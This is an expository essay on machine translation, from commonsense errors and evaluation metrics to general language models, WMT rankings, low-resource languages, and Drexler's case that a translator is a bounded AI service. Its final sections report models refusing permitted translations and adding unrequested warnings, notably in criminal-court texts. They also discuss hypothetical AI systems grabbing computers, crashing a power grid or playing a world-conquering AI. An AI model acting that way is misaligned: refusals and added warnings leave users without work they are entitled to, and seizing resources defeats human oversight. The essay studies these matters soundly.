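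A text can even become harder to translate while losing its references to the world. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced words in existing texts, guided by the predictions of the network from Proietti and colleagues. In one original, the Iraq Study Group presented its report at noon. The new version is "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today", and its predicted difficulty is 71 percent, up from 53. Many readers will not know the American commission in the original, but a translator can render its name almost word for word. Across 200 texts, the average score on a neural measure fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and human checkers confirmed that the translations were worse.

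Missing world knowledge is therefore one cause of the remaining errors, but nobody has worked out its share. A tester could estimate it by taking a sample of major errors and giving the system the missing fact for each. If a note that City is a football club corrected the translation of "draw", the tester could count that error as a lack of knowledge. Some corrections might come from the reminder to think about football rather than from the fact itself, so a fair test would also need a control group with true but irrelevant notes.

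### Do automatic scores notice nonsense?

Developers use automatic scores to choose between systems and, increasingly, to train them. If a score doesn't penalize violations of common sense, developers have little reason to fix them. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) tested whether scores penalize such violations in *ACES*, a collection of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference translation, a good translation and a translation with a particular error. The good translation should score higher than the one with the error.

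Some examples require common sense. In one, the source and the reference say only that the air in a house was cooler than in an apartment. Of the two translations being compared, one adds that the apartment had a broken air conditioner, and the other that the house did. Only the first makes sense, but counting the words that match the reference gives no basis for preferring it.

The result for each measure is

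τ = (right choices − wrong choices) / (right choices + wrong choices)

where a tie counts as wrong. The share of right choices is therefore (1 + τ) / 2. The examples that Amrhein and colleagues group under "real-world knowledge" gave these results:

| Measure | τ | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.77 | 12% |
| COMET-20 | 0.27 | 63% |
| COMET-22 | 0.57 | 79% |
| Best measure, a version of MetricX | 0.74 | 87% |
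| Average of 24 measures | 0.28 | 64% |

However, this group contains much easier examples. In one, the reference is "I hated every bit of school", and the measure has to score "loathed" above "loved". BLEU gives both the same score because neither word matches the reference, and the tie counts as an error. A good result for the whole group therefore doesn't prove that a measure can identify which building has the broken air conditioner.

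Amrhein and colleagues also tried the commonsense examples with the explanatory clause left in the source and missing only from the reference. The clause gives a measure more information if the measure uses the source. Six of the seven measures that used a reference improved by 3 percentage points or less, while six of the seven that worked without one improved by about 8 to 17 points. The measures with a reference apparently compared the translation mostly with that reference and made little use of the source.

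These measures date from 2022 or earlier, and many developers now use large language models as judges instead. Kocmi and colleagues tested both approaches on 24,000 translated passages. A judge based on GPT-5.4 agreed with people about how two translations compared in 51 percent of cases, counting ties, while a widely used neural measure reached 45 percent and a relative of BLEU 44 percent. These figures cover all kinds of errors, so they don't show how well the new judges detect violations of common sense. GPT-4's results on the commonsense benchmark CRoW suggest that the new judges should detect more of these violations than BLEU but still miss some.

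Weaknesses in a judge can affect the system that learns from it. During one stage of training, Cohere's developers used a language model to reward their system for good translations. Quality fell in a few languages with little data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages, and they needed another stage to repair the damage. They also used automatic judges to select training texts, dropping a text as too easy if the judge found no serious errors in its translation. If a judge missed that the air conditioner was in the wrong building, this method would remove the kind of example the system could learn from.

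## How did translation become one ability of general language models?

Cohere made its translation model by retraining a general language model called Command A+. Ten years earlier, researchers were designing networks specifically for translation, and one of those designs became the basis of general language models.

### One network for many languages

In 2016, Google started to replace its phrase-based system with a neural one. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, which Google trained separately for each pair of languages. The system broke rare words into pieces, so it could process a name like "Yerres" that wasn't in its vocabulary. Google estimated from human ratings that the new system made 60 percent fewer errors on average than the old one. However, the raters saw only isolated, simple sentences,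 and the later dispute over human parity showed that such a test can miss many faults.

Training a separate network for every language pair soon becomes impractical. A hundred languages form 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions, and most, such as Icelandic to Swahili, have few translated texts to learn from. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google (2017), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one network on several pairs. They kept the network's design and only added a marker for the target language to the start of each source sentence.

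The network could then translate between languages that it had never seen paired. One version learned from English–Spanish and English–Portuguese texts, in both directions. Johnson and colleagues then had it translate Portuguese directly into Spanish:

| How the system translated Portuguese into Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network that had never seen the two languages paired | 24.8 |
| Two steps, through English | 30.9 |
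| A network trained on Portuguese–Spanish texts | 31.5 |

Translating through English still gave better results than translating directly. But in training, the network had only seen Portuguese translated into English, so it must have learned something about Portuguese that it could also use to write Spanish. A little more training on Portuguese–Spanish texts raised the score to 31.8.

The next change was to the network itself. Google's 2016 system read a sentence one piece at a time. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. It compares all the pieces of a sentence with each other at once, using the formula

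attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Each piece has three lists of numbers: a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The program compares the query of one piece with the keys of all the others. The softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the piece's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. Dividing the results by the square root of d, the length of the keys, keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. In the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, the new representation of "it" can include information directly from both nouns and from "big", however far away they are.

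Vaswani and colleagues tested the design mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 BLEU from English into German, over 2 points more than the best earlier systems. From English into French, it scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. But nothing in the formula is specific to translation. OpenAI's GPT models kept a version of the decoder, dropped the separate encoder, and learned to predict ordinary text.

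### Translation as a continuation of text

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They had removed non-English pages from its training data, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. To get a French translation, they gave the model several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence with an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating from English into French, which is close to useless, and 11.5 translating from French into English.

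GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger, and about 7 percent of the words in its training data were not English. Brown and colleagues (2020) report these BLEU scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

| Direction | No sample translations | One sample | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
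| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

A single sample translation nearly doubled GPT-3's score from Romanian into English. Nobody can learn Romanian from one sentence, so the model must already have understood much of it, and the sample mainly showed it what kind of text should come next. Even 64 samples did little for translation into Romanian. Writing a language well takes more practice than understanding it, and GPT-3 had seen far more English than Romanian.

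Some of this ability probably comes from translations that happen to be in the training data. A news article may quote a politician in French and add the English in brackets. A network predicting the bracketed English will make fewer mistakes if it uses the French. Training on millions of such passages is much like training on sentence pairs. Untranslated text can also help, because words for the same thing appear in similar contexts in many languages. For example, French and English articles about the Seine both mention Paris, bridges and the Channel.

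Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured the first of these sources in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They searched the training data of PaLM, a large Google language model whose developers had not deliberately included any translation examples. About 1.4 percent of the passages contained text in two languages, and 0.34 percent contained at least one sentence with its translation. These passages provided more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. Specialised systems, such as those Vamvas and Sennrich tested, have learned from similar amounts.

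Finding these pairs doesn't show that PaLM needed them. Languages with many accidental translations also had more untranslated text, so good results in those languages could come from either. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained small models with and without the bilingual passages. Removing the passages made translation substantially worse, but the loss was smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion, which suggests that larger models depend less on these examples. This trend may not extend to PaLM's 540 billion parameters, since nobody retrained the full model without the translations. The results contradict the common claim that language models learned to translate without ever seeing a translation.

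### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

A language that is almost absent from the training data provides a cleaner test. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in western New Guinea, and very little text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, along with a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One person also learned Kalamang from the same material. The scores below measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference translation.

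| Direction | Best language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The models could read only selected passages of the book at a time. A year later, Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. The result looked like strong evidence that a model can read the rules of an unfamiliar language and apply them, as a linguist would.

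Aycock and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). A grammar book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and many example sentences with English translations. The researchers gave the models each part separately. They found that almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences, and found no evidence that the models used the explanations effectively when translating. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation network, trained further on the book's translated sentences, did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

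The grammar explanations helped the models with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, but not with translation. GPT-4 had similar trouble using the facts it was given on CRoW. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones that reason at length before answering might use the rules better.

### Concepts shared between languages

How much general knowledge helps a model translate depends partly on how the model stores it. If a model kept everything it learned from English text separate from what it learned from French text, an English article about the Yerres would not help it choose *rivière*.

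Johnson and colleagues looked for a shared representation in Google's multilingual system. They took 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean versions and plotted the network's internal numbers as it translated them. The numbers formed groups by meaning, with all three versions of a sentence in the same group. The sharing was evidently incomplete in the network for Portuguese and Spanish, where some translations between the two languages lay in a separate region and tended to be of lower quality.

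In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 prompts that called for a single word, such as the Chinese for a French word. They converted the numbers in each layer into the word that the model would produce if it stopped there. In the middle layers this was often the English word, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because most of the training text was English. They preferred this explanation to the possibility that the model translates everything through English.

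In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues tested this by changing the network's internal numbers. Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian word for "lemon" and another for the Chinese word for "book". Copying numbers from certain layers of the first run into the second can change the concept but not the target language, so the model produces the Chinese word for "lemon". In another test, replacing a concept's numbers with their average over several languages slightly improved the translations. If the model stored a separate concept for each language, averaging should have made them worse.

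Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model answered with a synonym in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between French and English was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

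These interventions are good evidence that models can share concepts across languages, at least for simple words. They don't show that facts about rivers or job titles are equally available in every language. The languages tested are all well represented in training data, and sharing may be much weaker for languages that rarely appear there.

### How the rankings changed

WMT, the annual conference whose tests the previous section discussed, has compared general models with translation systems since 2023. That year, its organisers subtitled their report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". GPT-4 was competitive for several language pairs but not consistently the best.

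By 2024, general models ranked at the top in translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) ranked systems for 11 language pairs by human ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had not built for translation, came first in 9 pairs. Tower, which the translation company Unbabel had made by retraining one of Meta's Llama models, came first in 8. Systems with no clear difference between them shared a place, so both could come first for the same pair. The human reference translations were in the top group for only 7 pairs, so in the other 4 the raters preferred at least one machine translation system.

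Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems and collected human ratings for half of the 30 language pairs. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most wins, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. Dranch presumably means the leading language models, since some small ones translated very badly.

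The automatic scores from the same year give a different impression. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined several measures into one rank, with 1 as the best. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the results included these:

| System | Combined rank | CometKiwi, a neural measure | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0.658 | 75.0 |
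| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.552 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.534 | 84.1 |
| NLLB, an older translation network | 18.0 | 0.499 | 51.2 |

The small translation model scored higher than the two large general models on the neural measure, but lower when GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 might be biased towards its own style, but the other judge, Cohere's Command A, also ranked Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT. Some developers train their systems to score well on the measures used in this ranking, and the organisers warned that this can inflate the results. Human ratings are therefore better evidence, and they were higher for the general models.

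WMT (2026) planned to add instructions about formality, glossaries, style and file formats to its translation task, and told participants that failing to follow one would count as an error. A traditional system that takes only a source sentence has no way to receive such instructions. Success now depends partly on following instructions, which general models had already learned to do for other purposes.

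The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the year's findings report as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" means that raters see several translations of a document side by side. "Dynamic" means that the software assigns fewer ratings to systems that are doing badly. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the software that WMT used for this. It can prioritise the leading systems while still sampling some of the others at random, which saves money but leaves the order of the weaker systems less certain. Kocmi (2026) also announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the comparison of language models would focus on those with public weights. A first place in 2026 therefore no longer necessarily means, as it largely did in 2025, that a system beat the best closed models.

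The University of Amsterdam entered a model with 12 billion parameters in 2025. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes its entry a year later, which used no specially trained translation model and relied entirely on Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model writes a translation and then improves it seven times. Gemini compares the eight versions in pairs, in both orders because the order can affect its choice, and selects a winner for each model. It then chooses between the two winners by comparing each with the other model's versions. This takes 142 comparisons per text.

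Such a judge is better than the older measures, but far from reliable. Wu and colleagues tested Gemini as a judge on translations that people had rated in 2025. Gemini picked people's favorite of eight Chinese translations of an English text in 20 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. For Russian, it picked the favorite in 36 percent.

Developers have also published their own scores on the 2026 test. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent, presents a translation model that has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each piece of text. In the table, TransRubric is Tencent's scoring method, which averages scores from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. GEMBA uses an open model from OpenAI. Some systems reason in writing before they translate.

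| System | Reasons first | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | No | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | No | 66.5 | 67.0 |

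DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first on a measure for which it is also one of the two judges, so its lead there is somewhat suspect. Hy-MT3 is 3.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on TransRubric but only 0.2 behind on GEMBA, where it is ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The large gap to Microsoft Translator appears on both measures and is much more convincing than the ranking among the top systems.

The best general models therefore lead when cost and speed don't matter. A much smaller model trained for translation can come close, and may be the better choice because it needs little computing power. Traditional commercial services are behind on difficult texts.

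### Languages with little text

General models do well in some languages that have relatively little text online, but they have no advantage in a language that barely appears in their training data. Tens of millions of people in India and Nepal speak Bhojpuri. In 2025, the WMT organisers scored translations into it only by their overlap with a human translation, because they did not trust the neural measures in this language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 35.6, while NLLB, which Meta had designed for 200 languages, many of them with little data, scored 34.3. Qwen3-235B scored 29.2, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 2.3.

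Specialised training can close much of the gap. Hy-MT2, the previous version of Tencent's model, officially covered 38 languages and scored 63.9 on translation between Chinese and 64 others. Hy-MT3 scored 91.5 on the same 64 after Tencent expanded its coverage. In a test of translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, the commercial service of the Chinese company iFlytek scored 76.8, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 70.7 without reasoning and 92.2 with it. This test also used DeepSeek as a judge, but GPT-6.1-Sol scored almost the same with reasoning, at 92.1.

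Many languages are not in any of these tests. In 2026, Meta claimed that its Omnilingual MT project could translate more than 1,600 languages, which is under a quarter of the roughly 7,000 in the world. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues point out in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) that a language may be on such a list because of a few thousand sentences of scripture, with no test of whether speakers find the output useful. Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, is missing from Omnilingual MT's release, NLLB and Google Translate, although it has official status in one Brazilian municipality.

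Carraro and colleagues collected about 14,500 sentence pairs in Portuguese and Nheengatu. Many come from the Brazilian constitution, which fifteen Indigenous translators had spent two years translating. They retrained NLLB on these pairs and scored its translations into Nheengatu by their overlap with human translations. It scored about 32 out of 100 on articles of the constitution left out of its training data, and neither longer training nor a larger network helped much. Adding transcribed conversations improved its translation of speech by 24 to 27 points but made no difference to written text.

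General knowledge helped little with the missing part. A frontier language model can explain what a federal state is, but it can't infer which Nheengatu expression the translators chose for it. Spelling also varies in the written sources. In the constitution, the plural of "state" appears as *istadu-ita* 63 times and as *istadu-itá* 23 times. Giving the system a glossary raised the share of terms it translated as expected from 51.5 to 66.2 percent. Carraro and colleagues also tried having a language model correct the output, without success. They then had Claude Fable 5 translate *Le Petit Prince* into Portuguese and paired the result with an existing Nheengatu version, but adding these pairs made the system slightly worse.

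These results agree with those from AmericasNLP, a series of competitions for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Carraro and colleagues report that retrained versions of NLLB remain the strongest systems there for translating into these languages, while prompting a language model with a grammar book works mainly for translating out of them. Some developers still use even older methods for languages with hardly any text. Machine Translate's programme for 2026 includes a system for Northern Sámi and English that its developer built by writing rules and combining dictionaries, much as Hutchins described in 1991.

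### General models in translation products

Google Translate adopted general language models gradually. In 2024, Google used PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, to help add 110 languages. In December 2025, it announced that Gemini would improve text translation in the app and on the web, starting in the United States and India with translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Google's example was the idiom "stealing my thunder", which the service should no longer translate word for word. Users still paste in text and receive a translation, so the change of model is hardly visible.

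In January 2026, Google also released TranslateGemma, a set of models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters for 55 languages. Its developers retrained Gemma 3, a family of general models, on translations by people and by Gemini, and then rewarded the models for output that scored highly on automatic measures. According to Google, the version with 12 billion parameters translated better than the original Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The comparison used an automatic measure closely related to one used in the training rewards, so it may exaggerate the gain.

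Cohere's North Small Translate is a more detailed example of such retraining. Kocmi and colleagues first trained Command A+ to follow instructions of all kinds and extended it from 35 languages to 50. They then trained it on translations that other models had produced and an automatic judge had approved. They considered pairs of a worse and a better translation the most critical training data. To make each pair, the model wrote a draft, a second model marked the errors, and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Training then made the model more likely to produce the corrected version and less likely to produce the original draft. Because the mistakes were the model's own, this addressed its actual weaknesses.

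Other exercises taught the model the kind of judgement that translation requires. To teach formality, the developers collected texts in eight languages, had a language model label them as formal or informal, and translated them into English. The model being trained then learned to reproduce each original from the English and the label, which is the kind of choice a translator makes between *tú* and *usted* for "you". The developers also gave it glossaries, some of which included words related to the text's topic but absent from the text, so that it would learn not to use every word on the list.

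The next table compares the result with the original model and other systems. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the translations for the WMT 2026 scores. The scores for WMT24++, an easier test, come from a neural measure. The last column shows how often each system used the term a glossary required.

| System | WMT 2026 | WMT24++ | Glossary terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7% |
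| DeepL | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 79.5 | 79.2 | 92.1% |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 | 68.7% |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1% |

Retraining improved Command A+ by 7.1 points on the harder test but slightly lowered its score on the easier one, where Google Translate looks as good as anything else. Google's result may also depend on which of its engines Cohere used, since Google sells access to both an older neural system and a newer one based on a language model. Kocmi and colleagues left out models with more than a trillion parameters, so the table doesn't show that North Small Translate is better than the largest general models. They also disclose that the lead author helps to organise WMT.

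### A return to narrow systems?

The new translation models resemble the specialised systems of the past in that their developers train them for one purpose and judge them by how well they serve it. But their knowledge is much broader than that of a system like Météo, which covered only weather forecasts. North Small Translate starts with everything that Command A+ learned from general text, and its further training adds to this instead of replacing it.

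Cohere's developers had practical reasons to keep their model general. Users ask for translations in many ways, and training with one fixed request made the model too dependent on that wording. So the developers used thousands of variants of the request in many languages and kept general instructions in the data, although many fewer in the second stage. The model should therefore still be able to perform tasks other than translation, whereas a retrained NLLB can only translate because its developers never trained it to do anything else.

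Most of these systems are therefore better described as general models with a narrowed use. The narrowing can happen at different points. Tencent and Cohere change the model's weights, which makes translation its strongest ability. The Amsterdam team leaves the weights alone and narrows the use by prompting the model to output only the translation. Google Translate narrows the use mainly through the product, which offers a text box and a choice of languages instead of a conversation.

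It is less clear how much general ability survives retraining. Cohere's comparison covers translation and related tasks, such as preserving the format of a web page, but not chemistry questions or programming. Retraining can weaken skills that the developers don't practise. The title of one paper in the 2026 programme says that common methods against such forgetting fail to preserve even the ability to follow instructions about translation. A direct test would give a model the same questions before and after retraining, including both facts that matter for translation, such as where the Yerres ends, and tasks that don't, such as writing a program. If scores fell only on the unrelated tasks, the developers would have made the model narrower without removing what a translator needs.

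## Does a translator with broad knowledge remain a bounded service?

When Drexler chose translation as his example of a safe AI service in 2019, Google Translate ran on networks that could only translate. Many machine translators are now general language models put to a narrow use. Some of his argument still applies to them, but whether the rest does depends on how a company trains the model and what it connects the model to.

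### Drexler's argument

The argument answers a worry about AI systems that pursue goals. Around 1990, Minsky remarked that even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could lead a system to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued more generally that, for a wide range of goals, a system will do better if it keeps running, gains resources and becomes more capable. A translator that reasoned this way might try to take over other people's computers.

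Drexler thought that translation gives a system no reason to do this:

1. Knowledge of every kind can improve a translation.
2. However much the system knows, it remains a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another.
3. Each job ends with its output, so long-term plans would not help with it.
4. Developers want good translations at a low cost. If they optimize a system for both, any computation spent on something else counts against it, and training tends to remove it.
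5. Even superhuman knowledge therefore need not lead to strategic behaviour, such as a plan to gain influence or prevent a shutdown.

The third step matters most. Bostrom's reasoning applies to goals that concern the future, and according to Drexler, Google's system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. Taking over a data centre would not help it translate the sentence about the Yerres, though it might well help a system whose goal was to produce as many good translations as possible over the next century. The usual training doesn't reward such a goal, since each translation is scored separately, but a system might conceivably acquire one anyway.

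The fourth step needs a small correction, because developers often accept much more computation for better quality, as the Amsterdam team did with its 142 comparisons per text. But that computation still goes into the translation, as Drexler's argument requires.

In earlier work, Drexler had discussed making AI safer by limiting what each part of a system knows. He thought this would work badly for translation. One part of a network might specialise in chemistry and another in history, but translating a book on the history of chemistry requires both. Developers should therefore divide knowledge in whatever way gives the best translations, and rely on training to keep the system to its task.

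Drexler used the training data, the measure of success and the limits on time and computing power as an implicit definition of the task, in place of a formal one. This works for ordinary text, but training examples give little guidance on unusual cases. Sentence pairs from news articles don't show how to handle a web address or a row of emojis, and some general models refuse to translate such input.

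He expected many tasks to resemble translation, but he called the full range "an open question". He thought broad knowledge would be harmless in itself for a system that drives cars or plans a city's transport. The same knowledge could be enormously dangerous in an autonomous company that maximizes profit without constraints.

### Three different limits

Drexler's argument combines three limits on a system: what it can output and affect, what it is able to do, and what it is disposed to do, meaning what it actually does when it receives a text. One limit can hold without the others. A court interpreter is able to give the defendant legal advice, and nothing stops her from saying it aloud, but her training and professional rules make it unlikely. The table applies the three limits to different kinds of translator.

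| | Dedicated translation network | Language model retrained for translation | General assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can output and affect | Text | Text | Text, files, messages, websites |
| Is able to do | Translate | Translate, and often much more | Translate, write programs, plan, search |
| Is disposed to do | Translate every input | Translate nearly every input | Usually translate, sometimes refuse or comment |

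The limit on output is the easiest to check. In a 2018 talk, Drexler described a translator as a mathematical function from character string to character string, and said he would not call it an agent. But a language model that writes computer viruses also fits that description. Such a system can act on the world only through the text it produces, but the description doesn't restrict which text that is. Text can also do harm through its readers, for example if a service gives millions of users the same slant.

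An assistant with tools doesn't have even this limit. To translate a file, it has to open the file and save the result, and many assistants can also send email or use websites. In the same talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, makes plans and interacts with the world. An assistant that plans its way through a folder of documents fits this description fairly well, although its task is still bounded. In his report, Drexler also warns about such connections. In one example, a system with full internet access learns to maximize the money in certain accounts, and might do so by betting that share prices will fall and then crashing a power grid. A translation assistant has no such objective, but the example shows that Drexler thought a system's safety depends partly on what it is connected to.

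A company can restore much of the limit by allowing the assistant only to read one file and write one new file. If the software enforcing this works properly, the assistant cannot send an email, whatever the model produces.

### What a retrained model can still do

Dedicated networks, such as the small ones in Firefox, can only translate, but a general model retrained for translation may still be able to do other things. To preserve those abilities, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tower+*, included programming, mathematics and general instructions along with translation at every stage of training. They report that their smaller models often did better than larger general ones such as Llama 3.3 70B.

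*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) also reports that Google's retrained models could still work with images, which plain text translation doesn't require, and had become better at translating the text in them. This is weaker evidence of general ability than the results for Tower+, since translating a street sign in a photograph is still translation.

When Drexler returned to his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology was now translating, summarising, holding conversations and writing programs. He still thought the idea of services fitted what companies were doing, because they adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. In his view, this kept the models focused, if imperfectly. He also thought general ability made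 models easier to specialise.

He was less reassuring about what these models could do outside their intended tasks. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play an AI that plans to conquer the world, if a prompt leads it to. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed in 2019.

This revision weakens the original example. Google Translate in 2019 was limited in all three ways, so there was little need to ask which limit made it safe. A general model that translates has no comparable limit on its abilities, so its safety depends on what it is connected to and how reliably it keeps to the task.

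### How well general models keep to the task

Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined how eight general language models handled the 2024 WMT texts in eight target languages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label refusals, multiple translations and added comments in the outputs, and judged about 90 percent of the labels they checked to be correct. GPT-4 and Aya 23 rarely produced any of these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's departures from plain translation were mainly refusals, especially when a text seemed harmful or protected by copyright. Gemini and Mistral Large tended to refuse texts that were not really language, such as web addresses, emojis and code. Social media posts accounted for 68 percent of the refusals and news for 3 percent.

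Comments were most common when the source text was short. In 83 percent of these cases, the model gave several translations, usually with hints about when each would be suitable. A careful human translator might do the same for "The doctor arrived late", and a person sending one email may be grateful for the choice. But a program that subtitles films would show the whole list on the screen. Whether such an output stays within the task depends on who or what receives it.

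These habits affected the rankings. On one automatic measure, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages. When Briakou and colleagues left out every text on which any model had refused or commented, it was in the top group for six. The omitted texts may also have been harder, but the change suggests that Gemini often lost points because it hadn't kept to the expected format rather than because it couldn't translate. Prompting models to output only the translation worked quite well against the comments, but Briakou and colleagues expected refusals to be harder to prevent.

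Refusals are a practical problem for courts. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations, and its criminal cases often describe violence and sexual abuse. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five similar models on 100 of the most disturbing passages from the court's public rulings. They used each passage in German, French, Italian and English and submitted every request three times. Three other language models judged the outputs by majority vote. The table gives the results for translation.

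| Model | Refused | Added a warning or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning to about a quarter of its translations. A judge could see such a warning as an attempt to influence her view of the case. Responses also varied with the target language. Llama refused 13.6 percent of translations into French and 1.9 percent of those into German, and Gemma's warnings were about twice as common in English as in Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covers languages unevenly. They also estimate that chance accounts for 27 percent of the variation in refusals, so a clerk who repeats a request may get a different response.

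The result for Qwen3 shows how hard it is to establish what a model is disposed to do. The test included 7,200 translation requests per model. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as

3/n = 3/7,200 ≈ 0.04%

with 95 percent confidence. That would be about 400 refusals in a million requests. The uncertainty is really larger, because all the requests came from the same 100 passages. The passages are also extreme, so none of the rates in the table apply to everyday text.

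Rates on more ordinary sentences are much lower. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned empty responses for 0.55 percent of translations and PaLM 2 for 0.12 percent, all for sentences that touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter in Czech.

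Retraining a model for translation seems to reduce refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (Meta, 2025) studied abusive comments in 17 languages, using machine translation into English so that an English classifier could judge them. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version retrained on translation examples. An automatic detector found fewer refusals by the retrained model in every language. People then checked a sample, in five languages, of texts that the original model had apparently refused, and the retrained model had translated all of them.

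The detector made mistakes, and only 40 percent of the Levantine Arabic cases in the sample were real refusals. The sample also came from texts that the original model had trouble with, so it could not reveal new refusals by the retrained one. The comparison still supports Drexler's view that training for one task focuses a system on it. It also shows that a focused system is not necessarily harmless, because a translator that never refuses will translate threats. Moderators who have to read those threats still need the translations.

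A system that always tries to translate can still fail to produce a translation. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) used a language detector to find outputs in the wrong language, including English sentences returned unchanged. GemmaX2, a language model adapted for translation, had excellent quality scores, but over 70 percent of its outputs for Japanese, Czech and Turkish failed this check. LLaMAX, another model of this type, failed it more than 99 percent of the time for Turkish and Japanese. Rates this high probably come from a fault in the setup or in the training for those languages. Among the dedicated neural systems, only Opus had a high failure rate, and only for Turkish. Its model covers several Turkic languages, so it may sometimes have produced the wrong one.

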